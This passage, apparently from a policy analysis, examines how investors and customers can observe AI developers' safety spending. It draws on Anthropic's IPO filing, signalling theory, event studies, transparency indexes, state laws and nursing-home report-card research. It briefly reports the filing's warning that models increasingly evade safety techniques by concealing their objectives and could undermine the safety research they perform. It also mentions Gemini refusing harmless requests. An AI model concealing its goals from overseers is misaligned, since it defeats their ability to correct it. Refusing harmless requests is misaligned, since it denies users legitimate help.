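The third-quarter results are the first in which investors can look for an effect of visible safety costs on sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. Fable 5 was back on sale throughout the third quarter, with its stricter cybersecurity classifier and, for most of the period, the rule on keeping business data. Mowshowitz lists the data rule among the reasons for the slower growth. He also mentions that people disliked three recent Opus models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive and that customers may use less AI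 in summer. Growth of 144% in a quarter would have been hard to repeat in any case. Investors therefore can't tell how much of the slowdown came from safety measures, even with detailed revenue figures.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic also states in the prospectus that its safety positioning may attract business customers and that a lapse could drive them away. The company depends heavily on a few customers. Dina reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and about 250 customers each pay more than $10 million a year. If one of the largest left after a safety failure, investors would soon see the lost revenue in the accounts.

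Business customers can't inspect most of the safety work they are supposedly paying for. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how buyers can learn about a quality they can't observe. In its example, employers can't tell before hiring whether an applicant will produce 1 unit of value or 2. Education level *y* costs a low-productivity worker *y* and a high-productivity worker, who may find studying easier, *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a standard *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

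A low-productivity worker skips the education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, that is, when *y*\* is above 1. A high-productivity worker gets it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, that is, when *y*\* is below 2. With any standard between 1 and 2, only high-productivity workers get the education, so employers can rely on the diploma even if the education teaches nothing useful.

A costly signal is therefore believable only if it costs careless developers more than careful ones and the buyer sees it. In the following invented example, customers will pay $100 million more to a developer they believe is careful.

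| Safety measure | Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer | Who adopts it to win trust | What customers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and hard to imitate | $60 million | $140 million | Only the careful one | Which developer is careful |
| Visible and easy to imitate | $20 million | $20 million | Both | Nothing |
| Hidden | $60 million | $140 million | Neither | Nothing |

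Refusals are mostly easy to imitate. A careless developer can add a crude filter that blocks every mention of a virus, and its customers will see as many refusals as a careful developer's customers do. A delay is a somewhat better signal because it is expensive, but it can cost a careless developer about the same as a careful one. The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview was a more convincing signal because software companies could check the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

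A dispute with the US government may be Anthropic's most expensive signal. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

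The dispute gives customers some reason to believe that Anthropic will give up business over how its models are used, since a company that only wanted to look responsible could have found a cheaper way to do it. A customer who worries about surveillance may trust Anthropic more as a result, while a defence contractor may decide that Anthropic's models are too risky to depend on. Anthropic warns in the filing that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers could postpone purchases or ask for additional contractual protection.

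Even this signal doesn't show how much a developer spends on safety research. A developer could turn down a military contract and cut its safety compute in the same week. Customers can't trust a developer more for spending they can't see, so a developer that wants to be known as careful has a reason to move money from hidden safety work to visible work, even when the hidden work would protect people better. Students in Spence's model similarly pay for an education that doesn't make them more productive.

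Statements about safety are weaker signals than spending or lost contracts because they cost almost nothing to make. The New Yorker reporters who investigated OpenAI's Superalignment team pointed out that the company had dropped safety from the main activities listed in its tax filing. Listing safety cost nothing, so its earlier presence proved little about what OpenAI spent. Its removal is slightly more informative because deleting it saved no money. The change fits the accounts of former staff who thought safety had become less of a priority, but whoever completed the form may have rewritten the description for unrelated reasons.

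### Frank warnings or legal drafting

Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors in the roughly 300-page filing and calls them "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company about to go public. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, from CBS News, quotes an expert as saying, "This is not an ordinary technology risk". Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Because Claude increasingly does the company's safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that research. Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

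Mowshowitz had almost the opposite impression. He thought Anthropic wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The filing mentions existential risk only briefly, he wrote, and mostly treats AI alignment as an everyday engineering problem. He accused the company of "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". But the day before, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had written that Anthropic sometimes did things he greatly appreciated, "including at substantial cost".

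Anthropic describes many dangers at length but says much less about how much profit it would give up to avoid them. This difference makes the two reactions easier to reconcile.

Ordinary legal caution could explain both. A company can face legal trouble for leaving out a risk that later materialises, but hardly ever for listing one that doesn't, so its lawyers have good reason to add warnings. They also have reason to avoid promises. If Anthropic told investors that it would delay a model for six months whenever its tests raised doubts, shareholders could sue when it waited only three. US law gives listed companies some protection for statements about the future, but not for those made in an initial public offering. Mowshowitz himself called most documents of this kind repetitive boilerplate.

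Some of the filing is specific to Anthropic. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The new passage on the Responsible Scaling Policy also describes Anthropic's own situation, so although lawyers may have insisted on the update, they couldn't have copied it from another prospectus.

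Amodei's September essay on pacing AI development was far blunter about the danger than the filing. The contrast supports Mowshowitz's description of the filing's tone, and legal drafting is enough to explain it. Whatever the reason for the tone, investors know that Anthropic might put safety ahead of profit, but can't tell how much profit it might give up.

### Why managers cut what investors cannot see

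Investors who can't see safety spending may still guess that managers are tempted to cut it. Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that this suspicion doesn't remove the temptation. In his model, managers make cuts even though investors understand exactly what they are doing. In the multitask model of OpenAI's research budget, by contrast, safety loses out because outsiders reward only what they can measure.

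The argument runs as follows:

1. Investors see a company's profit but not everything the managers did to produce it. Higher profit this year usually means higher profit in later years, so the share price rises when profit beats expectations.
2. Managers can raise this year's profit by cutting an investment that investors can't see. The company loses more later than it gains now.
3. Managers care about today's share price as well as the company's long-run value.
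4. Investors know all this, so they work out how much a manager in that position would cut and subtract it from the reported profit before valuing the shares.

A simplified version needs only a little algebra. Let *b* be the size of the hidden cut in millions of dollars, *m* the rise in the company's market value for each dollar of unexpected profit, and *w* the weight that managers put on the current share price. The net long-run loss is *k* × *b*²/2, which grows faster than the cut because managers drop the least useful projects first. The managers choose *b* to make

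*w* × *m* × *b* − (1 − *w*) × *k* × *b*²/2

as large as possible, which gives

*b* = *w* × *m* / ((1 − *w*) × *k*)

With invented values of *w* = 0.2, *m* = 10 and *k* = 0.05, the managers cut $50 million and the company loses $62.5 million in the long run. Investors expect the cut and subtract it, so the share price doesn't benefit. If the managers didn't make the cut, investors would still subtract $50 million, and the market would undervalue the company by $500 million.

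If investors could see the safety budget, they would subtract only what the managers had actually cut. A cut would no longer raise the share price, so *m* would in effect be zero, and the best choice of *b* would be zero too. In Stein's model, publishing the figure helps managers as well as shareholders, because managers stop making cuts that gain them nothing.

Safety research fits the model well in some respects. US accounting rules generally require companies to count research spending as an expense immediately, so cutting it raises profit at once, while the harm may take years to appear. At Anthropic, profit could instead rise through higher sales, as in the example of the reassigned chips.

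Anthropic's voting structure partly protects its managers from pressure over the share price. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Outside shareholders therefore can't remove managers for spending too much on safety, but they can sell their shares, which can lower the price. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power and other purchases at $895.4 billion, and the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Revenue will pay for much of the difference, but if Anthropic has to sell more shares, a low price will make raising money more expensive. In Stein's terms, *w* is probably lower at Anthropic than at a company with ordinary voting rights, though still above zero.

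Much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people outside the company that built it, an important feature that Stein's model leaves out. In the model, the hidden cut eventually hurts the company that makes it, so a patient shareholder would oppose it. With AI, shareholders who could see the whole safety budget and cared only about long-run profit might still want it smaller than the public would.

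There is good evidence that executives at ordinary companies think this way. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked 401 financial executives what their company might do if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said it would delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value.

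Accounting adjustments were much less popular. About 28%, for example, would draw on reserves set aside earlier. Graham and his colleagues linked this to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, which had made executives wary of anything that might look like manipulation. An auditor can challenge an accounting entry but has no grounds to object when a company runs fewer experiments.

The survey recorded what executives said they would do. Its question grouped research with advertising and maintenance, so it doesn't show that 80% would cut research in particular. None of the executives ran an AI company. A developer growing by 47% in a quarter may also worry less than a mature manufacturer about missing a profit target by a few million dollars. The pressure to meet profit targets could increase as growth slows and analysts begin to publish quarterly forecasts.

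### Share prices and safety news

Share prices could show directly whether investors punish safety costs. The usual method is an event study, which compares a share's movement after some news with its expected movement on an ordinary day:

unusual change = actual change − change expected from the rest of the market

The best-known older case is that of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In February 2024, its Gemini image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where this made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. On February 26, Alphabet's shares fell by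 about 4.4%, reducing its market value by roughly $90 billion. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.4% that day, so if Alphabet normally moved in line with the market, about 4 percentage points of the fall were specific to the company.

The fall is consistent with investors punishing a visible safeguard that misfired. But many people also took the pictures as a sign of political bias or poor management, and some investors already feared that Google was falling behind OpenAI. A capable competitor could have made the same mistake and lost less. The damage also didn't last, since Alphabet's shares reached a record high in late April after the company reported strong results and announced its first dividend. One day's trading can't separate these explanations or show how investors would respond to a safeguard that worked properly.

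Anthropic might eventually provide better evidence, because it publishes so much about its safety measures. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so by December 4 there had been only 11 trading days and 10 daily changes in closing price. Researchers normally use a hundred or more earlier trading days to estimate how a share moves with the market, so nobody can yet say how Anthropic's shares normally move.

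New shares also tend to move sharply while investors work out what the company is worth. If the price typically moves by 5% a day, a piece of safety news would have to move it by about 10% to stand out clearly. At the valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that Dina cites from press reports before the listing, a 10% move would be $150 billion to $200 billion. Analysts at the banks that sell a company's shares usually wait about 25 days before publishing their opinions, and Anthropic had 22 such banks. The record is too short and noisy to show whether Anthropic's investors reward or punish safety.

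The closest thing to a price reaction came before the listing. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's implied value fell by about 4% in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, on news of its third-quarter revenue. If the data-retention rule had reduced that revenue, part of the fall was due to a safety measure, but the weaker reception of some Claude models and competition from Astra could explain all of it.

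More trading days will help event studies measure only the safety costs that investors hear about. These studies need a date on which the news came out, and a delayed model or a new classifier usually has one. A cut in safety compute has no such date unless someone reveals it, and the share price may rise if the chips freed by the cut bring in more revenue.

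## Published frameworks, safety report cards and audits

Investors learn little about safety research from a company's accounts or share price, so they depend on what developers choose to publish about it. If a developer has promised a safety document, outsiders can at least notice when it doesn't appear.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and advertised its lead over competitors on industry benchmarks, but did not publish a model card (Google's name for a system card). *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) said on April 9 that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* said its writer could not think of a more significant model that had come out without any safety information. OpenAI had also launched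 a product, Deep Research, without a system card, but gave Transformer some information about its tests on request.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, about three weeks after the model's release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, reported that it was six pages long and that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its information on safety tests "meager". Google told them that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It said it considered the model a preview and planned a fuller technical report for the final version.

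In an August 2025 letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They cited the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks.

Journalists, policy specialists and legislators noticed the omission and immediately treated it as a safety matter. But they couldn't tell whether Google had skipped tests, released the model before finishing them, or finished them but not yet written them up. Transformer found Google particularly worrying because Wired had just reported that the company rushed product testing and that several reviewers had quit.

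There is no sign that users or investors reacted. Users could read the benchmark scores on the day of the launch and try the model themselves, and most had probably never opened a model card. Any negative effect on the share price would have been almost impossible to detect, because on April 9, the day Nolan and Kahn's article appeared, President Trump suspended most of his new tariffs and the S&P 500 rose by about 9.5%.

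Google published later model cards more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on November 18, 2025, the day the model came out. The criticism may have helped, but California had also by then passed a law requiring a report with each new frontier model.

### What the indexes score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. A company got one point for each kind of information it disclosed in enough detail, such as the size of its training data or the results of its risk tests. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, and the companies could then dispute the scores. IBM scored 95, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

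The average score on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stricter questions probably explain part of the fall, since only 9 indicators stayed the same. But companies also cooperated less. According to the project's website, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

The transparency index rewards disclosure regardless of its content, so a developer that does little safety work could still gain points by describing that work in detail. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead grades conduct. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

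The institute's campaigning on AI policy also affects the grades. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A careful developer therefore loses credit for disagreeing with a ban.

Neither index has an indicator for the share of resources that a company spends on safety:

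| Question | Transparency index (December 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power goes to safety? | One indicator on how computing power is divided among teams, with no separate safety share | No indicator |
| How much money goes to safety? | One indicator on the total cost of the model | No indicator |
| How many people work on safety? | One indicator on the organization chart | A survey question, but no indicator |
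| How long did testing take? | No indicator | A survey question on outside testers' access, but no indicator |

IBM, Writer and DeepSeek disclosed how they divided their computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine computing indicators, although Anthropic published its 6% figure nine months later. DeepSeek received an F from the Future of Life Institute, which shows that a company can be open about its chips without doing much safety work.

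IBM put the cost of a Granite model at $10 million, with $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the final training run and later training. Even this breakdown doesn't list safety separately, so the cost of any safety work is included in those categories.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, "10+". Even a developer with hundreds of safety researchers may withhold the number because it worries that it would look small beside its total workforce, or that a later fall would make news.

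Two companies reported on the questionnaire that the longest access they had given an outside tester was between two and three weeks. These answers don't cover the companies' own testing, which was the subject of the Financial Times report on OpenAI.

In its questionnaire response, Google DeepMind acknowledged that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the version it tested and the version it released, and that the summary model card had not mentioned them. Customers could hardly have discovered the changes by using the model.

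Published safety frameworks are better at exposing changes in a company's promises, because outsiders can compare each new version with the last. Five of the nine companies have one. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought the finding to a wider audience. But a company can cut the staff who carry out its framework without changing the text, and readers of the framework would not see the cut.

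### What the rules require

Three US states have passed laws regulating large frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of that year. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main duties. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

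The Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between the White House and developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

| Rule | Money and staff | Procedures | Incidents | Who receives the information |
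|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | Yes, in a published framework | Yes, within 15 days | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | Yes, in a published framework | Yes, within 72 hours | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | No published figures | Yes, with annual audits from 2028 | Similar to California | The public, the state and an independent auditor |
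| White House accord | Companies must have a safety team, but no minimum size has been announced | Yes, through internal controls | No duty announced | An outside auditor |

None of these rules appears to require developers to publish what they spend on safety or how many people work on it. How much the rules reveal depends on the kind of cost. SB 53 requires a report on risk assessments by the time a new frontier model comes out, so releasing a model before its report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now probably break California law. Under the incident rules, a state could learn of a serious loss of control over a model within days. But a quiet cut in safety compute would not itself violate the reporting requirement or count as an incident.

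SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promised in its framework to give safety research 20% of its computing power, regulators could penalize it for falling short. The risk of a penalty would make the promise more credible than the one OpenAI failed to keep, but it would also give the company a legal reason to leave out the number.

The fines are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity or the loss of a cautious business customer would probably cost more.

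Whistleblower protection may expose more about budgets than the reporting duties do, since most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's safety compute came from insiders. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law to the authorities. It may not protect someone who reports only that a research team lost half its chips, and it doesn't cover every conversation with a journalist. Company culture also matters, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement despite having a reasonable whistleblowing policy.

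Auditors could examine budgets and computing logs that a company would never publish, but whether they do depends on the standard they apply. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework has no reason to object to a small safety budget if the framework doesn't mention one. Under the White House accord, minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Companies may therefore have to choose an auditor before anyone knows exactly what the audit will cover.

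Outside testers may also lack independence from developers. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, though it told the institute that payment never depends on their conclusions. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have the final say over what their model cards report about outside tests. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow common standards and sign a public opinion. Outsiders would learn much more from AI audits if auditors could publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

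### When companies work towards the score

Publishing some measures of safety can draw effort away from the aspects of safety they leave out. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employment predicts this kind of shift. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues found it in an experiment with 126 factory workers in China. When the workers earned a bonus for each item they produced, they made more items, but the quality fell.

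Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, examined whether companies respond to public scores in the same way. In 2002 the US government began publishing quality measures for nursing homes, such as how many residents had pressure sores, under a programme called the Nursing Home Quality Initiative. The programme covered only some dimensions of care, so Lu could look at how scored and unscored quality changed after it began:

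- Quality improved on the dimensions that the government published and got worse on those it did not.
- There was no evidence that homes cut the resources they devoted to quality.
- Demand became sensitive to the published scores, which gave homes a reason to care about them.

If the homes didn't cut staff or other inputs, they probably redirected existing effort towards the scored dimensions. An AI developer could likewise keep the same number of safety researchers but move them from long-term work to whatever earns a better grade. An outsider who saw only the size of the safety budget would miss the change.

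Even a well-intentioned organization may shift its effort towards the kinds of quality that are disclosed. In a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit nursing homes did this as much as for-profit ones. Ownership still matters for the level of quality. In *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren (2012) found that for-profit homes in Minnesota provided lower quality on several dimensions, especially those that residents and their families could observe less easily. A developer with a public mission might therefore start out doing more hidden safety work than its rivals, but still neglect some of it once outsiders begin scoring its other safety work.

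Other research on nursing homes is more favourable to report cards. *Does information matter?* used data from 1999 to 2005 and relied on the same programme having reached pilot states before the others. The report cards had little general effect on quality or demand, but homes that faced more competition improved more. The demand result conflicts with Lu's. The competition result suggests that report cards can have benefits as well as harming unscored quality, because a published score can give competing homes a reason to improve.

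Customers may also pay more for a good score. The US government later gave nursing homes ratings of one to five stars. *Quality Reporting and Private Prices* (2014) found that average prices then rose 3.0 to 7.2% more at top-rated homes than at bottom-rated ones. This gave homes a financial reason to raise their ratings.

Fierce competition may not be enough to put AI developers in the favourable group, because their customers benefit less directly from safety than nursing home residents do from better care. Much of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe goes to people who never pay the developer, so customers have less reason to reward a good safety grade than to reward a more capable model. Nursing homes also report how often particular harms occur, so families can compare homes. The worst harms from AI are rare or have not happened yet, so graders have to rely on documents and test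 results.

That leaves AI developers plenty of room to optimize for the score. The AI Safety Index includes four sources of public benchmark results, and a developer could train its next model to do well on those tests. It could also improve the wording of its framework with little effort. The institute's reviewers noticed that companies had published fuller frameworks, but these often still lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits. This fits Lu's pattern, but it doesn't show that any developer moved effort away from less visible safety work. No study seems to have measured that at an AI company.

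Business customers may be the group most likely to get developers to disclose useful information. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on the transparency index as those that also serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks and therefore wants more information about it. Asking developers directly can also lead to disclosure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators during that year's assessment.

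### The case for publishing a safety share

Anthropic's 6% figure shows that a leading developer can publish the share of its research computing power that goes to safety. In theory, this should have forced its rivals to publish theirs. Suppose three companies devote 6%, 4% and 2% to safety, and customers prefer a higher share. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, 4%, for each company, so the first company gains by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 3% for the other two, so the second company gains by publishing as well. Customers can then infer the third company's 2% share even if it publishes nothing.

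Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this logic in separate papers in 1981. It works only if customers pay attention, treat silence as bad news and can trust the figures. No rival appears to have published its share in the 11 weeks since Anthropic did, so these conditions probably don't hold yet. A legal duty to publish would make them unnecessary, but it faces several objections.

If a company publishes the share of its resources that goes to safety, the easiest way to raise that share is to relabel other work as safety. Companies can also quote a large sum that covers much more than safety. When the Future of Life Institute asked about plans to keep advanced AI controllable, OpenAI mentioned its foundation's $25 billion commitment, which covers curing disease as well as making society more resilient to AI.

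Dean and Larsen's proposal for logs, random samples and audits would catch some false labels. A fixed definition would also help, as would requiring companies to recalculate earlier figures whenever they change the definition. Companies would mostly want to exaggerate the share, so a reported fall would be more believable than a reported rise, which is useful because outsiders most need to know about cuts.

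Developers may also object that their total computing use is a trade secret. Wan and colleagues think companies keep quiet about computing power because they have invested heavily in it and see it as a competitive advantage. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that a company can disclose the total. IBM reported using 5.30 × 10²⁴ calculations for its Granite 3.0 models, including experiments, which is about nine times what the final training run of one model used. But IBM's models are small, and OpenAI or Anthropic would reveal much more by publishing a total.

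A company can publish its safety share as a percentage without disclosing the total. The percentage could still help a competitor, because a sudden fall might mean that the company was concentrating its resources on its next model. Publishing the figure three months late would remove most of that advantage and still reveal a lasting cut to safety.

The objection that spending doesn't measure safety is harder to answer. Anthropic's later classifiers needed far less computing power than its early ones and refused fewer harmless requests. Ranking developers by safety compute would have penalized Anthropic for this improvement. A requirement could reduce the problem by counting research separately from running safeguards, but a good research team can also achieve more with fewer chips. Publication might even lower spending, if a company that spent 6% on safety learned that its competitors spent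 2%.

These are good reasons not to give companies points for a higher share, but weaker reasons to keep the figure secret. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from a difference between 5% and 6%, but a fall from 6% to 2% within half a year would justify asking the company what it had stopped doing. Relabelling can also hide only part of a large shortfall. If OpenAI had exaggerated Superalignment's share by six percentage points, the reported figure would still have been no more than 8%, against a promise of 20%.
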